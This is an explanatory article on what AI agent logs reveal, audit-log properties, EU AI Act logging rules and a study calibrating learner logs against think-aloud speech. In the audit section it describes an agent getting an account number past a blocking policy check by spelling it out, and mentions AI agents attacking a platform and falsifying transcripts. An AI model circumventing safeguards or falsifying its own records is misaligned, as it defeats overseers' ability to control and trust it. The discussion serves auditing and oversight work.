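# What the logged actions of AI agents reveal about the processes behind them, and how to calibrate agent logs

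## What an agent's log records and what "underlying process" can mean

In software, "AI agent" now usually means a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Some of that text is a request, such as to search a folder or run a program. Other software carries out the request and returns the result, which becomes part of the input the model uses to generate its next request. Each run leaves a log, also called a trace or transcript, which records the messages, requests and results in order. The log often includes timestamps and sometimes includes text in which the model reasons about the task.

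Developers, auditors and researchers read these logs to learn how the agent worked, as well as whether the task succeeded. They tend to describe the agent as they would a human worker, saying that it planned, checked, guessed or concealed something. These words describe processes, which readers have to infer from the actions in the log. That inference can be strong or very weak, depending on who wrote the line in question and what the reader means by "process".

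### One short run

Here is an invented log in the form that current coding agents produce. In it, a user wants the agent to fix a billing program that subtracts a customer's discount twice.

| Line | Event | Content | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User message | Request to fix the double discount | User |
| 2 | Tool call: search | Find "apply_discount" in the project | Model |
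| 3 | Tool result | Two matches, both in invoice.py | Search program |
| 4 | Tool call: read file | invoice.py | Model |
| 5 | Tool result | Full text of the file | File on disk |
| 6 | Tool call: edit file | Delete line 48, the second use of apply_discount | Model |
| 7 | Tool result | File updated | Editing tool |
| 8 | Tool call: run command | Run the invoice tests | Model |
| 9 | Tool result | 14 tests passed | Test program |
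| 10 | Final message | Removed the duplicate discount and verified the fix | Model |

The software that drives this exchange is called the harness, though the word has no settled definition. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives a common one, in which the harness is every part of the system other than the model. Some writers use "scaffold" for what a developer puts together before the run, such as the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the software that executes the run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses one term for both because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run. The broad sense is enough for reading logs.

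*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Lines 2 to 9 of the example are four passes through this loop. Line 10 contains no tool call, so the loop ends there. The prompt grows with every pass, so the file text in line 5 was part of the model's input when it generated the edit in line 6.

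*How tool use works*, a developer guide from another AI company, Anthropic, says that "the model never runs anything on its own". Line 8 is therefore only a request to run the tests. Line 9 is the evidence that they ran, and it is as reliable as the test program and the harness that passed along its output. Some tools run outside the customer's application. When a model on Anthropic's platform requests a web search, for example, Anthropic's servers perform it and send the application a record. The model also wrote line 10, and the only evidence for the word "verified" there is in lines 8 and 9.

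The log's labels can mislead readers about who wrote an entry. Before the first request in a session, Codex inserts a message that states the current folder and the type of command shell, and gives it the role "user", although no user typed it. A reader who takes every "user" line as a person's request would misread the run from its start. Many current models also generate intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before an answer or a tool call, and this text could appear in the log between lines 1 and 2. In the Codex items that Bolin prints, the reasoning entry consists of a short readable summary and a block of encrypted content, so someone reading the log can see the summary but not the reasoning itself.

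Developers also choose which events a log records, by adding code called instrumentation to the agent's software. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, finds that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep reasoning or the permissions under which an agent acted. This is because inputs and outputs pass through a point where a program can copy them, while reasoning and permissions reach the log only if some component exposes them. A log can therefore contain many details about inputs, outputs and timings that don't help explain why the agent acted.

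A complete log can also differ from the model's input. A model accepts a limited number of tokens at once, so when a Codex conversation grows past a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. A file that the agent read early in a long run may therefore still be in the log but no longer in the model's input.

### Effect, step and computation

A reader who asks what the agent was "really doing" may mean the *effect*, the *step* or the *computation*. The effect is what changed in the world outside the model, such as a file that is now a line shorter. The step is the part an action played in the task, such as locating the fault or checking the result, and the name of a step is a process label. The computation is whatever happened inside the model that made it emit this request and not another. "The agent checked its work" can be a claim about any of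 the three, and people easily switch between them.

A log gives its best evidence about an agent's effects, but even that evidence can be insufficient. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database now holds a reservation. To verify that, someone has to check the database, or at least a result line in the log that came from the database rather than the model.

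Take lines 8 and 9 of the example, the test run, and ask what they support.

The log entries are good evidence that the test program ran and 14 tests passed, unless the harness or the test program malfunctioned. They do not establish that the double discount is gone. If none of the 14 tests involves a customer with a discount, all of them would have passed before the edit too. A reader can resolve this uncertainty about what the tests cover by opening the test files.

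The step is an interpretation, though a fairly safe one here. The test run comes after an edit and before the final message, so "checking the result" is the natural label. If the same command had come between lines 1 and 2, it would more likely have been a way to reproduce the fault. The label therefore depends on the order of events and on what the reader knows about how people repair software.

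The two lines reveal very little about the computation. The model's internal state may have represented some doubt about the edit, which led to the call. The harness's standing instructions may require a test run before any final message. Or the model's training may have included so many runs in which tests follow an edit that the call was the most likely continuation. Anthropic's tool guide gives some support to the last possibility, because it reports that training optimized its models on thousands of successful runs that used the exact formats of certain standard tools, including the command line and the file editor. All of these computations would leave the same two lines in the log. "The agent ran the tests after the edit" is a sound statement about this run, "the agent checked the edit" is a reasonable one, and "the agent was unsure of the edit" is close to a guess.

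A log can also omit checking that did happen. After line 7, the edited file and the edit are in the model's input. A model could evaluate the change while processing that input, without a tool call, and the log would have no line for it. A missing test run is therefore evidence that no tests ran, but much weaker evidence that the model did no checking at all.

### Actions and processes correspond many to many

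What the reader wants can be written as a conditional probability:

P(process | action, context)

Inferring a process from a log means estimating the probability that the process was under way, given the logged action and its context. The context includes the earlier log lines, the instructions, the available tools and the harness. "Process" can mean a step or a computation, and the probability will usually differ between the two.

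The quantity that people tend to have in their heads is the reverse one, P(action | process, context): an agent that is checking its work will probably run the tests. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(process | action, context) = P(action | process, context) × P(process | context) / P(action | context)

The denominator adds up the probabilities of all the ways the action could have come about, including through other processes. In an invented example, an agent that is checking its work runs the tests as its next action 90% of the time, an agent that is locating a fault does so 30% of the time, and no other step involves tests. Before the first edit, 80% of actions are part of locating the fault and 5% are part of checking, so a test run is a check with probability 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.24), or about 16%. After an edit, 20% of actions are part of locating and 40% are part of checking, so the same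 command is a check with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. A rule that labels every test run "checking" would therefore do well late in such runs and badly early in them, even though the 90% is the same throughout.

If two computations would produce the same call equally often in the same context, seeing that call in the log doesn't change the odds between them, however carefully we read it. Only evidence that is more likely under one computation than the other can change the odds. Such evidence could come from a different action, a change in the circumstances, or a look inside the model.

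Researchers who study human learners face the same difficulty when they read the logs of study software for signs that students plan and monitor their own learning. Fan, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards investigating the validity of measurement of self-regulated learning*, point out that a student who highlights a passage may be monitoring their own understanding or just working to understand the text. Opening the planning tool might be planning, orientation (getting one's bearings in the task) or, late in a session, monitoring. Other patterns in such logs match no process in the theory. One process can also lead to different actions. For example, a coding agent can check an edit by running tests, rereading the file or comparing the old version with the new.

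Analysts also need to define the formula's terms before estimating them. Many agents use "run command" for a test run, a folder listing and the deletion of a database, so the raw event type is a poor unit, and analysts often merge or rename events before labeling them. Wang and colleagues warn that records from different systems can have the same format and type but different meanings. They add that when a person or a model divides a log into meaningful segments, a second attempt on the same log may produce different boundaries and labels. An estimate of P(process | action, context) therefore applies to the set of actions and labels used to make it, and there is no reason to expect it to hold unchanged for another agent.

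Chance also affects what an agent does, because the model samples its tokens at random from a distribution. As Gunsilius and colleagues note, the same input can therefore produce different outputs. The example log records only one run, and another run from the same request might have skipped the tests. A claim about what this agent generally does needs more than one log as evidence.

### What makes a reading valid

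Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether an observation means what the observer takes it to mean. A construct is something that cannot be observed directly, such as anxiety, mathematical ability or, here, checking. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the standard account, defines validity as an overall judgment of how far empirical evidence and theoretical rationales together support the interpretations and actions based on a score. On this account, validity is a property of how a test score or log is interpreted, not of the test or log itself. "Line 8 shows that the tests were requested" and "line 8 shows doubt" are two interpretations of the same record, and each needs its own support.

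Messick defined "score" broadly, as any coding or summary of consistencies in behaviour, and he allowed scores to describe objects and institutions as well as persons. Process labels on an agent's log fit that definition. He also held, in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none", and that new findings can raise or lower it.

A theory defines what a label such as "checking the result" means, and evidence helps test whether the label applies. The theory might define checking as getting information on whether an edit worked and using it to choose the next action. On that definition, the agent should go back to the code when the tests fail and move on when they pass. Logs in which failures lead to repairs would support the label, while logs in which the agent announces success after failed tests would count against it. Evidence is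 also needed to test rival explanations of why the agent ran the tests. If the test runs disappeared once a developer deleted the standing instruction to run them, that would count against the claim that doubt had prompted them. The label might well survive even then, since a worker who checks because the rules require it is still checking.

Messick describes two faults that any such measure can have. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct. For example, a rule that counts only test runs as checking misses an agent that rereads its edit. A measure can also be too broad and pick up things unrelated to the construct. For example, the count of test runs goes up if one harness splits a test suite into ten commands while another runs it in one. The same rule can have both faults, and the second is a particular problem when comparing agents that run in different harnesses.

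Fan and colleagues applied Messick's definition of validity to earlier research on learners' logs and found that researchers had rarely examined or documented the validity of their interpretations. Examining it requires a second source of evidence about the process, and for human subjects the obvious source is what they say.

### Reports during and after the work

*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) makes the usual distinction between concurrent reports, which people give while deciding, typically by thinking aloud, and retrospective reports, which they give afterwards. The case for treating concurrent reports as evidence rests on Ericsson and Simon's proposal, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), that people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. They insisted that verbal reports are data like any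 other, and that anyone who uses them must therefore explain how people produce them and what can disturb that process. A person asked an hour later has to reconstruct what happened, and may report what they believe they did.

Agents produce text that looks like both kinds. A chain of thought that precedes a tool call is concurrent in its timing, and the final message in line 10, with its "verified the fix", is retrospective. But the account of human reports doesn't fully apply to agents. A model writing a final message usually has the earlier lines in its input, so it can restate them where a person would have to remember. The message is therefore a fair guide to the actions if the run was short enough for everything to remain in the input, but it adds little independent evidence about the computations. The model also takes its own chain of thought back in as input, with the aim of a more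 accurate answer, so that text is part of the work as well as a possible report on it. The timing of the text doesn't show whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the action.

Some logs contain reasoning that a separate system inferred, rather than a concurrent or retrospective report from the agent. Wang and colleagues describe one such system, Watson, which takes an agent's observable inputs and outputs and reconstructs the reasoning that might have connected them. The reconstruction can appear in the processed log next to the tool calls and read much like a chain of thought, but it is an interpretation of the log and needs the same support as any other interpretation.

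## Audit logs of agents: which questions the record can answer

Auditors mostly ask about effects, which logs record best. Someone complains about something an agent did, and the auditor reads back through the log to find out how it happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an external service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The auditor has to find out what happened, whether it complied with company policy, and who or what was responsible.

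Nian and colleagues write the verdict of such an audit as five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Each of the five items depends on a different property of the log. The action under audit, s, depends on action recoverability, and the context in which it occurred, c, depends on lifecycle coverage. The finding under a stated policy, ν, is either "comply" or "violate" and depends on policy checkability. The responsible component or chain of components, r, depends on responsibility attribution. Whatever protects the record from alteration, σ, depends on evidence integrity. Any one of these properties can fail while the other four appear to hold.

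### Missing contents and missing context

Suppose the log shows that the agent called the email tool at 14:02 and that the call succeeded, but omits the recipient and the text. The action is then *covered* but not *recoverable*, because the auditor knows that it took place but can't reconstruct it. The paper has separate metrics for the coverage and the recoverability of policy-relevant actions, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents.

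Action coverage rate = actions with at least one recorded field / all policy-relevant actions

Record fidelity = the average, over covered actions, of (needed fields that survive / needed fields)

Suppose a run has four such actions: the record query, the external request, an approval and the email. Each needs four fields for its type, who started it, its contents and its result. A log that keeps only the type of each action has a coverage rate of 1 and a fidelity of 0.25. A log that keeps everything except the text of the email has a fidelity of about 0.94, yet an auditor investigating a disclosure needs that field more than most of the other fifteen. A log with high average fidelity may therefore still lack the information needed to settle a particular complaint.

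The metrics also compare the log with what happened, so nobody can compute them from the log alone. A developer can measure coverage in a test by recording the same run with a second instrument. An auditor reviewing a past run has to assume that its coverage was as good as in the test.

The email case also shows how missing context can mislead an auditor. In the paper's version, the auditor can see only the query and the email, so the run looks ordinary. The log omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent retried with modified content, and a person approved the second attempt. With the full record, an auditor would think worse of the agent's conduct because of the blocked attempt, but would also hold the person who approved the second one partly responsible.

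Nian and colleagues measure this with lifecycle phase coverage, the share of a run's phases that the auditor can identify from the log, and gap burden, the amount of the run that falls in unobserved phases. The two can differ widely because a log that covers 90% of phases may be missing one step or a thousand. If the log shows no approval for the email, neither metric helps an auditor determine whether nobody approved it or nobody recorded the approval. Systems may need to write explicit markers when a phase begins and ends, and the paper leaves this as an open measurement problem.

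| Missing from the log | What the auditor can still establish | What the auditor cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Text and recipient of the email | The agent called the email tool | Whether the email disclosed anything, and to whom |
| The blocked first attempt | An email went out after the query | Whether the agent reworked a message that a policy check had stopped |
| The approval | The email's text, recipient and time | Whether a person authorized it |
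| The link from the employee's request to the call | Which component sent the email | Who started the chain of events |
| Protection against alteration | What the entries contain now | Whether the system originally wrote them that way |

### When no verdict is possible

In this framework, policy checkability covers only structural policies, which are rules a program can check. One of the paper's examples is "tool X requires prior user approval". A program that applies such a rule to a log can return comply, violate, or undecidable, which the paper writes as ⊥. Undecidable means the log lacks information the rule depends on, so studying the same log further won't help.

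Proposition 1 in the paper makes this precise. Let F be the set of fields that a policy requires, and S the set of steps that could supply evidence for it. If some field in F is missing from the recorded fields of every step in S, the policy is undecidable. Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep, and it follows almost directly from the definition, since a decidable policy needs every field in F to appear somewhere among the recorded fields of S. The result matters in practice because developers choose a log's fields once, for all runs. If the format has no place for approvals, every rule that depends on approval is undecidable in every run, even if the log records ten times as many events.

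The proposition gives a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for an audit. The proof pools fields across steps, so an approval field that remains in the log for the blocked draft counts as present even if the entry for the sent email lacks one. The condition can also be too strict. For example, a rule might require approval for emails to outsiders. If the log shows that the recipient works for the company, the email satisfies the rule without approval, but a checker that lists approval among the required fields would still return ⊥ if that field is missing.

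A bigger limitation is that the paper's framework excludes rules about meaning, including the one at issue in the complaint: "The agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer." A complete log lets the auditor read the email, but a person still has to judge whether it contains too much information. The company could substitute a structural rule that a program can check, such as a ban on external messages after access to customer records unless a sanitizing step comes in between. However, an email that follows this rule may still identify the customer.

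Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, show what automatic rule checking looks like in practice. Their language builds on linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about the order of events. A rule might, for example, require that every search eventually lead to a citation:

G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point" and F means "at some later point". A program can check such rules on a finished trace, or on the trace so far before each new call. Before a call, it can't yet tell whether the trace satisfies the example rule, because a citation may still come, so the system defers such rules until the run ends. Waiting doesn't help when a rule can't be checked because a field is missing.

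Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve artificial procedures with arithmetic tools, with 360 runs per model in each setting. In one setting, the checker blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it. This improved compliance for five models and slightly reduced it for two strong ones. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations of a rule, gave the worst results for four of the seven. The researchers had exact rules to check against because they generated each task from a known correct procedure. A company with a real email agent has to write its own rules, and the checker's accuracy depends on those rules.

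One of their rules comes close to a claim about how the model worked. It requires every file name, identifier or number in a final answer to appear in some tool result. In their example, two runs give the same correct answer about a codebase, one after searching and reading files and the other without retrieving anything. The rule distinguishes the two runs, but it shows only that the first run's tool results contained the information. Even after reading the file, the model might have generated the name from its training data, and the log would look the same.

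### Who was responsible, and whether the log is genuine

To trace responsibility, the auditor needs the chain that leads from the email back to whoever started it. The chain might run from the mail service to the tool, to a third-party skill (a package of instructions and code for a particular job), to the agent, and to the employee. The paper's main metric, attribution completeness, is the share of actions for which the log preserves the whole chain. In one example, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a skill that retrieves sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, the auditor can identify only the immediate executor. Even a complete chain shows only who called whom, and whether the employee or the skill's vendor is to blame depends on contracts and law.

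All of this assumes the log is genuine. Nian and colleagues rank protection on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can alter entries unnoticed. At level 1, the system only accepts new entries and prevents deletion or reordering. Level 2 adds a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. Each entry in the chain contains the hash of the previous one, so altering an entry breaks the link after it. At level 3, the system also signs entries digitally, so outsiders can verify them without trusting the system that stored them.

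These measures protect an entry from the moment the system writes or signs it. If someone signs a log a week after the event, the signature can't reveal changes made during that week. A signature also doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was signed, which matters if the agent can influence what goes into its own log. Falsified transcripts were part of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents attacked a platform that hosts AI models.

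### How strong the evidence for an audit gap is

Nian and colleagues support their position with three studies, each of which uses a tool they built themselves.

Agent Audit scans source code without running it. It reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool function accepted unvalidated input from the model. These findings concern security rather than logging, but the authors argue that a system which fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce a trustworthy record. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a function can accept dangerous input and still log it accurately. The raw count may also overstate the number of defects. When the authors scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the tool, automatic triage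 marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects.

The most useful result for a developer is that the checks made by Aegis, the second tool, add negligible delay compared with a model's response time. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it executes, checks it against policies, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. A call held for review waits as long as the reviewer takes. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had assembled, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.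 In the email case, its records would preserve the arguments, the blocked attempt, the approval and part of the responsibility chain. The chain would be incomplete because Aegis captures the immediate executor and the session but not everything upstream.

The third study covers cases where the logs no longer exist. A method called implicit execution tracing adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later detect which agent wrote which passage of a shared text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harsher test that stripped all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the other methods. The method works only if someone installed it beforehand, and it recovers only authorship and the order of passages. The auditor in the email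 case could not use it to find a blocked draft or an approval that left no trace in the final text.

The studies make a good case that better records are feasible. They give less evidence of how bad current logs are, since none of them measured the five properties on a deployed system. The authors list this among their limitations, along with the lack of any complete audit from start to finish. They formally define a run as auditable when each metric reaches a threshold, but give no guidance on where to set the thresholds.

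### What current logging captures

Many developers already trace their agents with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording operations in software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start and end times and a pointer to the operation that contains it. For the email agent, one span would represent the whole run, and nested spans would represent each call to the model, the database and the mail service. An auditor can see from the nesting which operation started which, but not which customer record supplied the sentence that caused the complaint.

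In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues compare 16 logging approaches by where they log, what they log and how. The location can be the whole run, a single call to a model or tool, or a message between agents or components. Most approaches record local calls well, but fewer preserve the connections between agents, which an auditor needs to follow a delegated task. Some approaches also record agents' identities and changing states.

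How a system captures events affects how far an auditor can rely on them. Most approaches put the logging code inside the agent's own software, where it has access to details such as the current task. A few intercept traffic at the boundary instead. AgentSight, for example, observes encrypted connections and the operating system from outside the agent's program. A boundary logger can record what the agent's software sent to the mail server, regardless of the agent's internal log, but it may not be able to identify the task or user the message belonged to. Wang and colleagues find that few approaches combine the two methods. Having both records would be valuable when an email is disputed, because a mismatch between them would expose an error or a falsified entry.

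Provenance graphs are meant to show which record led to which sentence. Their nodes are pieces of information and operations, connected by labelled links. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between what influenced an outcome and what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence that the action was right. In the email case, the auditor would want a link from a row in the customer database to a line in the email.

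Someone has to draw that link, however. If the email contains an account number that appears in the query result and nowhere else in the model's input, the link is close to certain. If the email only describes the customer's situation in general terms, the link is an inference, though it may look just as solid in the graph. The survey's scheme therefore labels how each link came about. The survey also found little reporting of tamper-evident traces, and no benchmark in its catalogue tests a complete provenance chain. The works were chosen by following citations from 15 starting points, without an independent second reader, so these findings describe the literature the survey reached and not all logging practice.

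### Legal requirements and draft standards

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Under the article's second paragraph, the logs serve three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring by the organizations that use it. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems.

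An agent that emails customers is therefore subject to Article 12 only if its intended purpose places it in a high-risk category. Even then, the article's three purposes for logging don't specify whether to record fields such as arguments, blocked attempts or approvals. A provider could argue that a log of bare tool calls is enough, and a regulator could reasonably answer that nobody can identify a risky disclosure from it.

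The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which are the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For product-related systems under Annex I, such as AI in medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page gives 2 August 2028.

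Some technical proposals still use the old date. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for agents, and its 19 August 2026 revision has the high-risk duties taking effect that month. It also wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires conformity with recognized standards. The document is one person's proposal, and nobody has to follow it. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Its header gives its intended status as a standard, but the IETF's tracker listed the March version as an individual draft with no intended status. The August version expires on 19 February 2027.

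The format protects the integrity of the log well but makes the original data hard to recover. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, and signatures are optional. The format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records to protect privacy, and stores only hashes of a tool's parameters and responses. An auditor could not read the disputed email from the audit record alone. If the auditor obtained the email from its recipient and the exact original parameters were available, they might be able to recompute the hash and confirm a match. The draft lets operators keep the raw data in a separate system, but the audit then depends on that system too.

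The August revision adds a field for whether a record was made before, during or after the action. If a policy check denies a call, the denial must be recorded first, because an entry written afterwards doesn't prove that anything stopped the call. The format also has optional fields for an agent's "confidence" and the number of "alternatives considered", but the field definitions include no method for measuring either. In a sample record of a payment decision, the values are 0.97 and 2. A hash chain can prove that nobody altered these values later, but it can't prove that the model considered two alternatives.

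Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested an IETF meeting to form a working group on records that connect a user's intent, the permissions in force and the resulting actions across organizations. In late May 2026 the request was still marked "Proposed".

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a software developer's post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, proposes a stricter standard. It argues that a log is evidence only if outsiders can verify it without trusting the operator, and that the Act in effect requires this. The first claim is persuasive in a dispute where the operator is accused. The second goes beyond the wording of Article 12, which mentions neither signatures nor independent verification. The developer publishes a tool for producing such records, and the post is not a Commission position.

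### Accountability without the model's inner states

Nian and colleagues argue that an audit should examine policy-relevant actions and does not need "every latent model state". The case for this is strong. If an agent's email harms a customer, the harm is the same whatever computation produced the email. Company policies restrict what an agent may read and send, so an auditor can apply them without a theory of how the model works. Actions also leave traces in other systems, such as the recipient's inbox, that the auditor can compare with the log. Many causes of an agent's actions lie outside the model, for example an updated skill or a careless approval. Nian and colleagues add that even a perfectly aligned model is unauditable inside a system with poor records.

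This is convincing for deciding whether a structural rule was broken and which components took part. The blocked first attempt is more difficult. Nian and colleagues want the auditor to be able to distinguish a clean execution from a "policy-circumventing retry". Suppose a complete log shows that the check stopped the first draft because it contained an account number in digits, and that the second draft passed with the number spelled out in words. The auditor can establish that the agent got the same information past the check, which is enough to find that the safeguard failed.

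The log is not enough to establish why the model produced the second draft. The model may have represented the check as an obstacle and the new wording as a way around it. Or it may have received an error message about digits and generated a version without them, with nothing inside it that corresponds to evasion. Both processes would leave the same two drafts in the log. The difference matters for what the company does next. A clearer error message might be enough if the model was only responding to the message, but a model that was evading the check might also find a way around the next one, perhaps in a task unrelated to email.

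A record of actions also doesn't show what the agent would have done in other circumstances. An auditor can't tell from the log of a single run, however complete, whether the agent would have sent the email if the employee had worded the request differently, or whether it would do the same again tomorrow. The record of human actions has a similar gap, since an approval entry shows that the employee approved the email but not that they read it.

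## Calibrating logs against thinking aloud: a study of 44 learners

People can say what they are thinking while they work, and researchers can compare that speech with the log of what they did. Fan and colleagues did this with 44 students at a Dutch university, whose average age was 21. They wrote rules for inferring processes such as planning or monitoring from clicks and keystrokes, compared the results with what each student was saying at that moment, and revised the rules. Their first set of rules, based on theory and discussion, disagreed with the speech more often than it agreed.

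### The task and the two recordings

Each student had 45 minutes to read about three topics and combine them in an essay of 300 to 400 words on what school will be like in 2035. The topics were artificial intelligence, how teachers can deal with differences between pupils, and how to support learners. The students worked in software with reading pages, an essay window and tools for highlighting, taking notes, planning their time, searching and checking a countdown timer. A server logged their page visits, keystrokes, clicks and scrolling.

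The students practised thinking aloud before starting, then did so throughout the recorded session. The experimenter prompted anyone who fell silent for long. Two coders divided the recordings into segments and coded them with an existing scheme for self-regulated learning, which is how learners plan, monitor and adjust their own work. For example, they coded one student's remark while reading the instructions, "these three topics are important in the task", as orientation.

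The scheme has seven processes. Four of them (orientation, planning, monitoring and evaluation) concern how learners manage their own learning. Two more are first reading and re-reading. The seventh, elaboration/organisation, covers connecting ideas, summarizing and most of the writing. The coders put remarks about motivation or procedure under "other", a category that the log rules never assign.

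The coders often disagreed with each other. Fan and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was between .53 and .65, and could have reached at most .81 or .82 given how often each coder used each code. If chance alone would make two coders agree on 30% of segments, for example, a kappa of .60 would mean that they agreed on 72%. A log reading that matched one coder perfectly would then differ from the other on 28% of segments. Fan and colleagues consider the agreement acceptable, but it limits how well any set of log rules could do.

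### From keystrokes to processes

The researchers inferred processes from the log in two stages. First, an *action library* converts raw events into 19 named actions. Keystrokes in the essay window become "write essay", keystrokes in the note tool become "note editing", and five minutes without activity becomes "off task". These names already involve some interpretation, because the log doesn't show whether a student who stops typing is thinking about the next sentence or looking at the reading page.

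A *process library* then assigns processes to actions or short sequences of actions. The first version had 33 rules, for patterns of one to three actions. Several people wrote it over many rounds of discussion, including the researcher who had developed the theoretical framework, the software's designer and a researcher who had run the sessions and coded the speech. Because the last of these worked on both the rules and the speech codes, the two weren't fully independent, and a shared view of what counts as monitoring could have raised the agreement between them.

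Opening the planning tool can mean different things early and late in a session, so the team made some rules depend on the time. Going from the instructions to the planning tool counted as planning in the first 15 minutes and as monitoring in the remaining 30.

A program called a parser applies the rules. Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2024), who later reused the library with other students, describe their parser in *Self-regulated Learning Processes in Secondary Education*. It tries the longest patterns first. When a pattern fits, the parser gives the pattern's process label to every action in it and continues from the action after the pattern. When no pattern fits, the parser moves on by one action.

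Suppose a student reads the instructions, navigates to a content page, reads it, makes a highlight, reads on and checks the timer. The library has a rule for instructions, navigation and reading, so the parser labels the first three actions as orientation. It labels the highlight and the reading after it as first reading, and the timer check as monitoring. The library also has a rule for reading, highlighting and reading again, but the parser can't apply it here because the first reading action is already part of the orientation pattern. The student's first minutes with the content therefore count as orientation. A parser that divided the sequence differently would label the same six actions differently.

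### Measuring agreement

Fan and colleagues placed the processes from the log and the codes from the speech on a common timeline. At any moment the two can match or differ, only one of them may be present, or both may be missing. The researchers summarized the comparison with four indicators. The first two count occasions and the other two measure time:

Sensitivity for process A = occasions when speech and log both indicate A / occasions when speech indicates A

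"Specificity" for process A = occasions when speech and log both indicate A / occasions when log indicates A

Match rate = matched time / (matched time + mismatched time)

Trace coverage = time with a process from the log / whole session

The name "specificity" is misleading, because the formula defines what is usually called positive predictive value, the share of the log's reports of a process that the speech confirms. Specificity normally means the share of occasions without the process on which the log correctly reports none. The two measures can differ greatly for a rare process. According to the speech codes, the students spent 0.11% of their time on evaluation, while the figure from the first process library was 2.65%. Even if all the evaluation in the speech fell within the time that the log rules labelled as evaluation, the positive predictive value by time would be only about 4%.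 Specificity in the usual sense would be above 97%, because nearly all the time without evaluation would be free of the label.

The match rate also needs care, because it ignores any time when one of the two sources is missing. Here is an invented session of 45 minutes:

| State | Process from the log | Code from the speech | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Yes | Yes, the same | 12 |
| Mismatch | Yes | Yes, a different one | 10 |
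| Trace only | Yes | No | 18 |
| Speech only | No | Yes | 3 |
| Neither | No | No | 2 |

The match rate is 12/22, or 55%, and trace coverage is 40/45, or 89%. Both are close to the study's final figures. But speech confirms the log reading for only 12 of the 45 minutes, or 27%. Of the 40 minutes the rules labelled, 18 have no speech code, so the match rate is 55% whether those labels are right or wrong. The rules are right for 30 of the 40 minutes, or 75%, if all 18 labels are correct, and for only 12, or 30%, if none are.

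Unconfirmed time was common in the real sessions too. The coders assigned no code to 41.66% of the total session time, whereas the first process library left only 3.19% of it without a process. A match rate of about 54% can therefore confirm the log reading for roughly a third of a session at most.

### Revising the rules

Before comparing anything, the researchers randomly chose 32 students as a training set and kept the other 12 for a final test. They did this to guard against overfitting, in which rules fit chance patterns in the data used to write them and then fail on new data.

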